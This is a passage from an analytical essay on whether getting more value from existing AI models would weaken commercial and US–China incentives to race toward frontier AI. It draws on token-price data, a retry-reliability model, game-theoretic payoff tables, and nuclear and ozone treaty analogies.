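The response could be much larger over several years, as they point out. A hospital won't rewrite its discharge process as soon as tokens get cheaper, but it may do so after prices have fallen for two years. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from about −0.7 to −1.5. It also covers only open-weight models, so we can't use it to tell whether a cheaper open model takes business from Claude.

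The same study also found that customers spent the savings from falling prices on better models, which bears more directly on premise 3. The price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell roughly a thousandfold in two years, yet the average price customers paid per token stayed about the same through 2025. On a scale compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, the median token came from a model scoring 0.30 in January 2025 and from one scoring 0.44 by the end of the year. In the journal version of the study, quoted in asator's newsletter *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, the economists write that firms "are upgrading to more capable models as prices fall."

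Most customers were upgrading to models well behind the leaders, so this is less of a problem for the proposal than it sounds. In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7, while nine tenths of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less. The models used for programming averaged 0.51, and those used for translation averaged 0.32. People who translate could have upgraded for years without needing a new frontier model. Programmers had less room to upgrade, and they account for about half of recent tokens on OpenRouter.

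### Who is missing from OpenRouter

OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, many at startups. The data leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, companies with their own OpenAI or Anthropic contracts, firms that run models on their own machines, and popular coding tools such as Cursor. Role-play is one of the largest uses after programming, so the data don't represent typical office use.

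Developers on OpenRouter can change models by editing a line of code, so OpenRouter data probably overstate how fast ordinary firms switch. Demirer and colleagues checked part of this with data from Microsoft's Azure cloud, where many customers are more established. More than half of firms there used a single model in a given month, and most of those that used several sent over 90% of their requests to one.

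Large companies that already had ChatGPT Enterprise in June 2025 were generating about four times as much text with it by March 2026, according to OpenAI figures cited in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026). Some of that growth must come from better models that OpenAI released in the meantime, so it's hard to say how much use would have grown under a freeze on new models.

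### Prices and shares in autumn 2026

By September 2026, American businesses were paying 68 cents per million tokens, down 41% from $1.15 in March, according to Ramp's payment data in Roytburg (2026), *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*. Another index, from Silicon Data, stood at 97 cents on September 1, less than half its summer peak, Park reported on the trade site Forkast. Labs had cut prices, including an 80% cut to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and customers had moved to cheaper models. More cuts followed on September 22. Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, reports that OpenAI's new models halved costs for its top business customers and that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5.

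Kharazian's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the share of tokens from frontier models such as Opus, Fable and Sol fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45%. Some companies had made a mid-priced model the default for their staff because it was good enough for most work. An earlier report, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis*, concluded that Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached the limit of what businesses would pay, and that its extra performance was no longer worth the price.

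This is the best evidence for premise 3. When firms had a good, cheap model, they moved work to it and used the frontier model for a smaller share of their work. But the 45% was still higher than at the start of July, and Roytburg notes that the prices Anthropic and OpenAI could charge rose after each big launch and then fell. So part of the decline in frontier use may be a cycle, in which customers try a new model on everything and later use it only for hard cases.

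Use of frontier models can also rise while their share falls. If the share drops from 53% to 45%, frontier use still rises if total use grows by more than 18%. Ramp's heaviest spenders cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August, while the price paid for Anthropic's models fell by 22% and for OpenAI's by 38%, which implies they used roughly 15% to 45% more tokens. Their use of frontier models was therefore probably flat or somewhat higher, though the share figures come from a wider group of firms.

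### Tokens are not dollars

The share going to cheap models looks far larger in some investors' reports. Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, wrote in August that 84% of tokens on OpenRouter did not come from state-of-the-art models, and that six models that handled most of the traffic offered 77% of frontier performance at 2.5% of Fable 5's price.

The footnotes narrow the claim. Tunguz matched the most used models that OpenRouter lists by name each week with their scores from Artificial Analysis. He counted a model as near the state of the art if it scored within 10% of that week's best. By that strict test, the frontier's share fell from about 17.5% in the sample's first thirteen weeks, starting in November 2025, to 14.6% in its last thirteen, ending in May. The six cheap models come from a single week in August. Ramp's 45% is higher because Ramp counts whole families of leading models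 and its customers are American businesses that mostly buy directly from the labs.

Both figures are also shares of tokens, and a frontier token costs much more than one from a cheaper model. If 16% of tokens sold at Fable 5's price and the other 84% at 2.5% of that price, the 16% would bring in 88% of the revenue. Token share is the better guide for a hospital that wants to know how much of its work it can do without the best model. Revenue matters more to the labs, because it pays for the next training run.

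The cloud company Vercel, whose AI Gateway also passes developers' requests to many models, publishes figures for both tokens and spending. In May, tokens on the gateway grew by 20% and spending by 43% (Vercel, *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend*, 2026). The Chinese company DeepSeek went from under 1% of tokens to 17% that month, with about 1% of spending. In June, tokens grew by 29% and spending by 27%, and open-weight models reached 29% of tokens on less than 4% of spending (Vercel, *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens*, 2026). In July, tokens grew by 59% and spending by 37%, and open-weight models had 36% of tokens and 8.6% of spending (Charles, *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%*, 2026).

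Multiplying the three monthly changes together shows that tokens and spending both grew about two and a half times from April to July, while the average price per token ended within about 1% of where it started. Falling prices can't explain this growth, so most of it must have come from new customers and new uses.

The same figures show that use of closed models can grow even as their share falls. These models, which only their developers and chosen partners can sell, went from 89% of tokens in April to 64% in July, but total use grew so much that customers used about 77% more closed-model tokens. From June to July alone, spending on closed models rose by 25% to 30%. Not all closed models are at the frontier, but Anthropic's models took more than 60% of July's spending, according to Vercel. OpenAI benefited less from the growth. Its tokens on the gateway nearly doubled between June and July,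 but Peterson calculates that their value at published prices rose by only about 15%.

Mills reports that Citadel Securities and Morgan Stanley say cheaper AI raises total demand, which fits the Jevons paradox, but gives none of the numbers behind their claims. The article's own example is DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, whose use on OpenRouter rose 172% in a week. Some of that use may have shifted from other models.

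The evidence from individual firms is mixed. Tunguz, in *Three forces are reshaping the AI cost structure*, quotes the software company Lindy, which moved all its traffic from Anthropic to DeepSeek and says it saves millions of dollars. That switch reduced demand for frontier models. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, sends simple requests to cheaper models and has in some cases kept its costs about level while its use grew exponentially. The savings paid for more use, some of it presumably still on expensive models.

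Business spending on AI is still rising across the economy. Firms in an Atlanta Fed survey (2026) spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. But Roytburg writes that the top 1% of businesses in Ramp's data drives about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. Kharazian reported that this top 1% spent a median of $7,400 per employee in the month of July, while the median firm spent $11.95.

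So far, cheap models have taken over a growing share of the work without reducing what customers spend on the leading labs. Anthropic's revenue, for example, kept growing through its price cuts. But all these figures come from months when the labs kept releasing better models, which may have led customers to spend more. During a real pause, the same growth in cheap models might take more business from frontier models, because those would no longer be improving.

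The concentration of spending favors one part of the proposal. If AI labor helped an ordinary hospital use ten times as much AI, this would add very little to the demand that pays for frontier training, although the same increase at a software company could add a lot.

### Would cheap models keep improving?

Most of the cheap models that customers now prefer are very new. In July 2026, 81% of tokens on Vercel's gateway went to models that hadn't been on it six months earlier. None of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had existed ten months earlier. Customers who turn down the newest frontier model still rely on a steady supply of new models.

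Much of the supply of cheap models depends on frontier work. Their developers copy methods that worked at larger scale and often use distillation, training a smaller model to imitate the output of a bigger one. A model trained this way can approach the bigger model's performance but is unlikely to surpass it.

Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) estimates how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. GLM 5.2, then the leading open-weight model, scored about as well on Artificial Analysis's index as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had six months earlier. An index score leaves out a lot, but if that lag is about right, open-weight models would catch up roughly six months after frontier development stopped.

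During a wait of 60 to 90 days, customers would therefore hardly notice a difference in the supply of cheap models. In a one-year pause, cheap models would keep improving for about six months, then improve more slowly. In a pause of several years, developers could still make a given level of ability cheaper, as they did with GPT-4's, but they would have no stronger model to use in training the cheap ones.

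The catch-up would make the pause easier for customers but harder for labs. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models of the same measured quality. Once a cheap model matched the best one on sale, a hospital could get frontier quality for a fraction of the price, and the lab that built the best model could charge much less for it. The lab would keep some revenue, because customers pay extra for reliability and support. But it would be increasingly tempted to build a better model to avoid competing on price, even as the public had less need for one.

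Peterson warns that companies trailing the frontier could stop publishing their models' weights, especially once they have nearly caught up and can sell access instead.

### Tasks that punish small errors

Even a small advantage in quality can be worth a lot in some kinds of work. *The Task Frontier Race* (2026) offers an economic theory of when this happens. It describes each task by its horizon, which is how long a chain of dependent steps the task needs, and its fragility, which is how little room the task leaves for noticing and correcting mistakes. Debugging code has a long horizon but low fragility, because a program can run tests and try again. Setting the dose of a medicine takes few steps but is fragile. Developing a drug has a long horizon and is also fragile.

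A model succeeds only if it can handle the length of the task and is reliable enough for its fragility. Suppose it can handle the length, and the task has n steps. If each attempt at a step works with probability π, and the model can retry a failed step ℓ times, then its chance of getting through the whole task is

(1 − (1 − π)^(1 + ℓ))^n

On a 100-step task, a cheap model might get 99% of steps right, while a frontier model might get 99.9% right.

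| | No retries | One retry per step |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model, 99% per step | 37% | 99.0% |
| Frontier model, 99.9% per step | 90% | 99.99% |

Without retries, the frontier model finishes the job more than twice as often as the cheap model, but with one retry the two are nearly equal. In the theory, customers choose the cheap model when it saves them more than they lose from its extra failures. If a finished task is worth $20 and the cheap model saves $1, the extra failures cost about 20 cents when retries are possible, so the customer should choose the cheap model. Without retries, the extra failures cost nearly $11, and the customer should pay for the frontier model.

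The theory fits some of the market data. Vercel observes that the cost of a use reflects "how expensive a wrong answer is" more than how many tokens it takes, and Vercel (2026) puts Anthropic's share of spending in high-stakes uses at 70% to 80% in May, compared with 65% overall. Coding fits less well. The theory treats coding as tolerant of errors, so cheap followers should do well there, but programmers on OpenRouter chose more capable models than any other group and moved to each new Claude at once. They did take up Grok Code Fast 1 in large numbers in the autumn of 2025, but xAI was giving it away through some apps. Tests catch only the mistakes someone thought to test for, so real coding may tolerate errors less well than the theory assumes.

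Tests, monitoring and the ability to undo a step make a task less fragile. Because the hospital checks doses, it gains less from a model that makes slightly fewer mistakes, so wider use of this kind should lower the demand for frontier models. If the hospital instead gave an agent long jobs that nobody could check, it would benefit from every small gain in reliability, and wider use would raise the demand. But retrying only helps when the check detects the mistake. If the check missed half of the errors, the cheap model in the example would finish only about 60% of tasks correctly.

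### Racing for customers who don't need a better model

Suppose the checks work, and customers get almost nothing from a stronger model. *The Task Frontier Race* shows that companies may still race to build one. A company's gain from a new model has two parts:

gain = s₁ × A + (s₁ − s₀) × W

W is the value of all the tasks existing models can do, and A is the value the new model adds. The company's share of the market is s₀ if it doesn't build the model and s₁ if it does. The first part of the formula is the company's share of the new value, and the second is the business it takes from its rivals.

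Suppose existing tasks are worth $100 billion, and a new model would add $1 billion but cost $5 billion to build. Building it would leave society $4 billion worse off. But if the model raises the company's share of the total value from 50% to 60%, the company gains 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 100, or $10.6 billion, which is more than twice what it spends. Its rivals face the same choice, so each has a reason to build a model that hardly anyone needs.

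The paper doesn't discuss restraint, but its formula poses a difficulty for premise 3, because getting more out of existing models raises W. If AI labor raised W from $100 billion to $140 billion, the gain from the same small improvement would rise to $14.6 billion, even though customers would need the new model no more than before.

The result depends on how many customers would change suppliers for a slightly better model. If the new model raised the company's share only from 50% to 52%, the company would gain about $3.3 billion even with W at $140 billion, and would lose money by building it. In everyday office work, where firms are already making mid-priced models the default, a slightly better frontier model may win few customers. It could still win enough of them to be worth building among the small group of heavy spenders who pay for most frontier development.

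## Does it ease the competition between states?

A government can stop its own companies from racing, for instance by making them use most of their computing power to serve customers, but it can't stop companies in another country. For governments, premise 4 therefore depends on whether getting more out of existing AI would make the United States and China more willing to wait for each other.

### A game for two countries

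Carlsmith gives an example with two countries that could each build superintelligence. If your country builds it first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction and a 50% chance of a world order that your country leads. If the rival builds it first, there is a 60% chance of extinction and a 40% chance of a world order that the rival leads. If neither rushes, the chance of extinction falls to 10%, and the world order that otherwise follows is somewhere between the two.

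Carlsmith thinks such a race may be closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how people often describe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would do better by rushing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither rushed. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone, so each wants to hunt the stag if the other will and the hare if not.

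He doesn't assign numerical values to the world orders. Suppose your country values a world it leads at 100, a shared order at 70, a world its rival leads at 40, and extinction at 0. Suppose also that if both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first.

| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You wait | 63 | 16 |
| You rush | 50 | 33 |

Your country does better by waiting if the rival waits (a payoff of 63, against 50 for rushing) and by rushing if the rival rushes (33, against 16 for waiting). This is a stag hunt, and your country does better on average by waiting if it is at least 57% sure that the rival will wait. If your country valued a shared order at only 50, the payoff of 63 would drop to 45. Rushing would then be better whatever the rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

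The rival has its own table, and may well believe that its own project is the safer one. Beliefs about the danger matter even more. A government that sees no risk of extinction gets 70 on average whether both rush or both wait, so it has no reason to want a joint slowdown. Carlsmith also describes a case where caution is easy to justify. Two hurried projects may be more dangerous than one, because either could fail. If two raised the risk of extinction to 80%, then when the rival rushed, joining the race would be worth 14 and staying out 16, so your country should still wait.

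### Adding the benefits of existing AI

Existing AI can change these numbers in several ways. Each row below adds a benefit worth 10 points to different squares of the table, except the row on defenses, which raises the value of a world led by the rival from 40 to 60.

| Effect of existing AI | How sure you must be that the rival will wait |
|---|---|
| No benefit | 57% |
| You benefit whatever either side does | 57% |
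| You benefit only if both wait | 43% |
| You benefit if you wait, whatever the rival does | 23% |
| Better defenses make the rival's lead less bad | 50% |
| You benefit only if you rush | 90% |

Most of the benefits discussed so far, such as a hospital's connected records, don't depend on whether governments race, so they belong in the row where nothing changes. The bad case from the cost calculation, in which reorganized workplaces make each new model more valuable, is closer to the last row.

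A benefit makes waiting more stable only if it depends on waiting. The value of chips that move from training to serving customers during a pause would qualify, and so would anything an agreement gave each side only while both kept to it. In the prisoner's dilemma version, a benefit of more than 5 points that depended on both sides waiting would turn the game into a stag hunt. But on a scale where 100 is the value of leading the world, half a percentage point of extra growth may be worth much less than 5 points.

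Defenses affect the competition differently, by reducing states' fear of their rivals. AI labor that repairs security flaws in power grids and hospitals limits what a rival could do with a better model. An hour of this work probably eases competition between states more than an hour spent on discharge letters.

### Does power come from inventing or from spreading?

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes the table's assumption that whoever builds the best AI first will lead the world. In his account, countries overtake one another by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, through their whole economy, more than by inventing it first or dominating one new industry. Above all, they need many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to each trade.

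He supports this with three industrial revolutions:

- Britain pulled ahead in the first because mechanization spread across many industries, helped by institutes that gave evening lectures to mechanics.
- Germany had the star chemists in the second, but the United States gained more because machine tools and interchangeable parts spread through its factories.
- Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s. Computers spread faster through the American economy, though, and Japan never overtook it.

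*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects four reviews of the book and his reply. Daniel Drezner finds the history persuasive but doubts its use to governments, since nobody can be sure in advance which technologies are general-purpose, and the payoff takes decades. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want to know which institutions work before the results are in, so that the theory isn't circular. David Kang argues that Japan was too small to overtake the United States, while China, with four times the American population, needs only a quarter of the American output per person to match the US economy.

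Ding answers that power depends on efficiency as well as size. Japan's economy reached 71% of the size of America's in the early 1990s. China's is now at about 65%, so it is further from catching up than Japan's was at its peak. He concedes that his theory doesn't settle which institutions work best.

If Ding is right, a country loses little power by slowing the frontier and gains power by spreading existing AI. A government could then hold back without feeling that it was falling behind. But rivals can spread AI too, so a program that helps a country's hospitals and factories is also part of the competition. Wei and Solingen raise a more basic doubt when they ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers so quickly and may drive its own spread. Ding's cases involve machines that people had to install over decades and that could not design their successors.

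### What the two governments are doing

China's official policy sounds much like Ding's advice. In August 2025 its State Council published the "AI Plus" plan to bring AI into industry, science, consumer goods, public services and government. The plan's targets are more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, though it's unclear how officials will measure adoption.

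The Trump administration called its July 2025 plan "Winning the AI Race", and the plan also names slow adoption in large organizations as a bottleneck and proposes places where firms can test AI under lighter rules. But when JPMorganChase compared the two countries in May 2026, it found that American strategy still concentrated on the best chips and models, while China emphasized rapid adoption at home, cheap open models that are good enough, and exports. Congress has worried a lot about American technology leaking to China. The House committee that heard Kyle Chan's *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) in April titled the hearing "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge".

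Several analysts conclude that the United States and China aren't running the same race. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) rejects the idea that there is one finish line and one winner. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that the lead on benchmarks changes monthly and argues that broad adoption is the better measure. A commentary published with Di Dongsheng's *China’s AI Strategy* calls the American pursuit of superintelligence "messianic" and a costly bet.

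China may not meet its adoption target, however. In his book, Ding judged that the United States was better placed to spread AI because China lagged in software engineering and in firms' use of earlier digital technology. That should make restraint at the frontier easier for the United States to accept, but less attractive to China unless AI Plus succeeds in spreading AI there.

### When the newest model matters most

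Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) took the opposite view to Ding's. It warned that AI would soon be powerful enough to repress citizens on an unprecedented scale and alter the balance of power among nations, so the United States and its allies had to stay ahead. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his ChinAI newsletter, Ding replied that the company holds such beliefs with unquestioning, religious confidence. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in policies that hold back Chinese competitors, but that doesn't make it wrong about the danger.

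Its case is strongest in hacking, where AISI found that newer models got much further than older ones on the same token budget. An attacker with the best model can find flaws that nobody has repaired because nobody else knows about them. A country can't make up for that by using older models in more offices, and each newly connected system gives the attacker another way in.

Military advantage sometimes depends on using a technology well and sometimes on just having it. Britain built the first aircraft carriers, but the American and Japanese navies learned to use them better, as the political scientist Michael Horowitz describes in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). The atomic bomb was different, since two were enough in 1945 and the rest of the army did not have to change. AI for logistics, drones and intelligence analysis looks more like the carrier, while a model that could break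 into almost any network would be more like the bomb.

A model that could speed up AI research enough to turn a lead of a few months into an unbeatable one would still give states a reason to compete. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* considers a lead big enough for dominance unlikely on either side, because it would take a breakthrough that others couldn't copy. A government that expects AI to improve itself rapidly has the strongest reason to want a slowdown, but also the strongest reason to fear a rival that doesn't slow down. A government that expects gradual progress can wait with less risk but sees less need to. Getting more value from existing models does little to ease the first government's fear, and the second may not be interested in restraint at all.

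### Plan A

The most detailed attempt to combine a slower frontier with broad diffusion is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. Its authors call it Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a forecast. In their scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios that the aim was to spread the change over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year" (*First look*, 2026).

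Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how the deal is supposed to work between governments that don't trust each other. The governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, which only a few companies can make. They would trace existing chips through sales records and move them to data centers that the other side can inspect. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that they would find about 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become dangerous. The monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop.

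Companies keep training and selling models, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. They publish their research, which lets others catch up, and people everywhere can use the resulting models. In the mid-2030s, development pauses at about the level of the best human experts, and AI systems at that level work on making superintelligence safe. If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the computing power the other has added since the deal began.

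Plan A supports only part of the argument about existing models, because most of its benefits come from far stronger systems, allowed in stages under the ceiling. It also shows why large benefits might not calm a rivalry. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one would grow about ninefold in ten years, and China would have reason to feel threatened. The plan therefore limits growth as well as AI. Existing models produce far less growth. If they added half a percentage point more a year to one economy than to the other, the relative size of the two would change by about 5% in ten years.

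Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a shared danger doesn't settle who ends up with more power. China would get access to American algorithms and time to catch up, and Washington is likely to reject a deal for exactly those reasons. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. This seems to me-

 the hardest objection to answer, because extra value from existing AI doesn't change who is ahead.

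The plan also leaves open how the two governments would settle a dispute about what to allow, other than by threatening each other's data centers. In *Executive summary*, hardlyworking1 lists the collapse of the initial treaty among the plan's possible failures. The authors themselves put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%.

### Would American restraint slow China too?

In its later proposals for domestic rules, the AI Futures Project argues that the United States could start alone. Chinese companies learn from American models by distillation and can steal weights and methods, so they would have less to copy if American models improved more slowly. American labs also can't yet keep out the spies of a major state, so if a lab races ahead, China may steal its best model soon after it is finished. A lab that slowed down and spent the time on security might even end up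 with a larger lead.

How much this would slow China depends on how much of its progress comes from copying the United States, which is an open question. Copying also becomes less useful as the follower catches up with the leader. The AI Futures Project thinks much of China's progress comes from copying, but still expects China to catch up with a halted United States in about a year. It proposes that the United States speed up again if Chinese dominance becomes imminent.

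By Carlsmith's figures, a leader could pause for longer if its rival had less computing power. He cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. A pause would probably slow progress in algorithms too, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments.

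Wider use of existing models slightly weakens this argument. Every answer a lab sells is possible training data for a competitor, so selling more answers makes distillation easier. But distillation mostly helps the competitor catch up with the models already on sale.

### Reactors in return for restraint

Governments have traded benefits for restraint before. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, they were promised access to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers agreed to negotiate on disarmament.

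*Spreading Temptation* (2009), by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons program and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced a military threat. Civilian projects train scientists and supply equipment that a weapons program can use, which makes a bomb cheaper and more tempting to build. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

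Nicholas Miller narrowed the finding in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), which found that countries with nuclear power programs were not significantly more likely to pursue weapons than countries without them. Such programs make a bomb technically easier to build, but they also attract scrutiny, which makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect. They also give a country more to lose from sanctions, because its power stations may depend on foreign fuel. Both results can be true, since Fuhrmann counted many kinds of cooperation agreements and Miller looked at energy programs.

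For AI, this suggests sharing finished services more freely than the means of making them. A country that relies on foreign models for its hospitals would lose a lot if the supplier cut it off, which is the mechanism Miller describes. Help with training methods or general agent software is closer to the kind of help that worried Fuhrmann.

The comparison with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty fails in two important ways. Inspectors can weigh uranium to check whether any is missing, but a thief can copy a model onto a few disks and leave the original in place. The treaty also let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and barred its other members from having them. An AI agreement would have to restrain the leading countries, and no country is ahead of them to share the benefits of advanced AI.

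### Substitutes for CFCs

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 did restrain the leading producers. It limited CFCs, chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer, and later amendments turned the limits into a phase-out. Substitutes made this affordable, and the prospect of limits helped produce them. The American company DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986 as regulation came closer. An AI company that expected a long pause would likewise have more reason to invest in existing models.

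Besides having cheap substitutes, the United States expected the Montreal Protocol to bring it large benefits. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports an American government estimate that the protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths. The estimated benefits were about $1.4 trillion even if the United States acted alone. In the two-country game, restraint was therefore its better choice whatever anyone else did.

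AI lacks that feature, because a country that waits alone still faces the danger from its rival's project. Substitutes for CFCs also fully replaced them, since a refrigerator only had to stay cold, and governments didn't fear that better refrigerants would let a rival dominate the world. Existing AI can replace some of the medical and economic value of a stronger model, but not a lead over another state.

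Cheating also matters more with AI. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell, and the damage to the ozone layer was small. With a single secret project to build superintelligence, there might not be time to correct the violation.

### Sharing the benefits with states that accept limits

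The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund paid the extra costs of developing countries that joined. Plan A makes a similar offer. Countries that agree to follow the rules receive data centers on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth that AI creates. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, lists the slower arrival of benefits among the drawbacks of halting frontier AI. It leaves open whether sharing benefits could help countries that threaten to sabotage each other's projects reach a verified agreement instead.

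An offer works as an incentive only if the supplier can withdraw it from a country that breaks the rules, and it is safe only if it doesn't help that country build a frontier model.

| What a country receives | Can the supplier withdraw it? | Does it help build a frontier model? |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model on foreign servers | Yes, at once | A little, through distillation |
| Chips in a local data center | Only with inspectors or built-in locks | Yes, unless they can only run models |
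| A model's published weights | No | Yes, as a starting point |
| Weather forecasts and similar narrow services | Yes | Hardly at all |
| A share of AI revenue | Yes | Only if the country spends it on that |

Existing models and narrow systems can help ease competition between states, because a supplier can share their use without revealing how to train the next model. Carlsmith considers it a serious problem that an international body approving each new model may need to see the developer's secrets, which a rival's government could then learn. Giving another country's hospitals access to an existing model avoids part of this problem, because it doesn't require anyone to approve a new one.

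But the safest offers are also the easiest to withdraw for reasons unrelated to cheating, such as a trade dispute. A government that fears this may build its own models instead, which would add a competitor. Longer contracts or servers in several countries would make an offer more credible, but also harder to withdraw from a country that cheats.

Benefit sharing is also likely to work best on the countries whose restraint matters least for now. A small state that could never have afforded a frontier model gives up little by promising not to build one, and gains a lot from better clinics and forecasts. China and the United States have less to gain because they already have good models of their own. As algorithms improve and training gets cheaper, more countries will be able to build dangerous systems or hide someone else's project, so their cooperation will matter more the longer a pause has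 to last.
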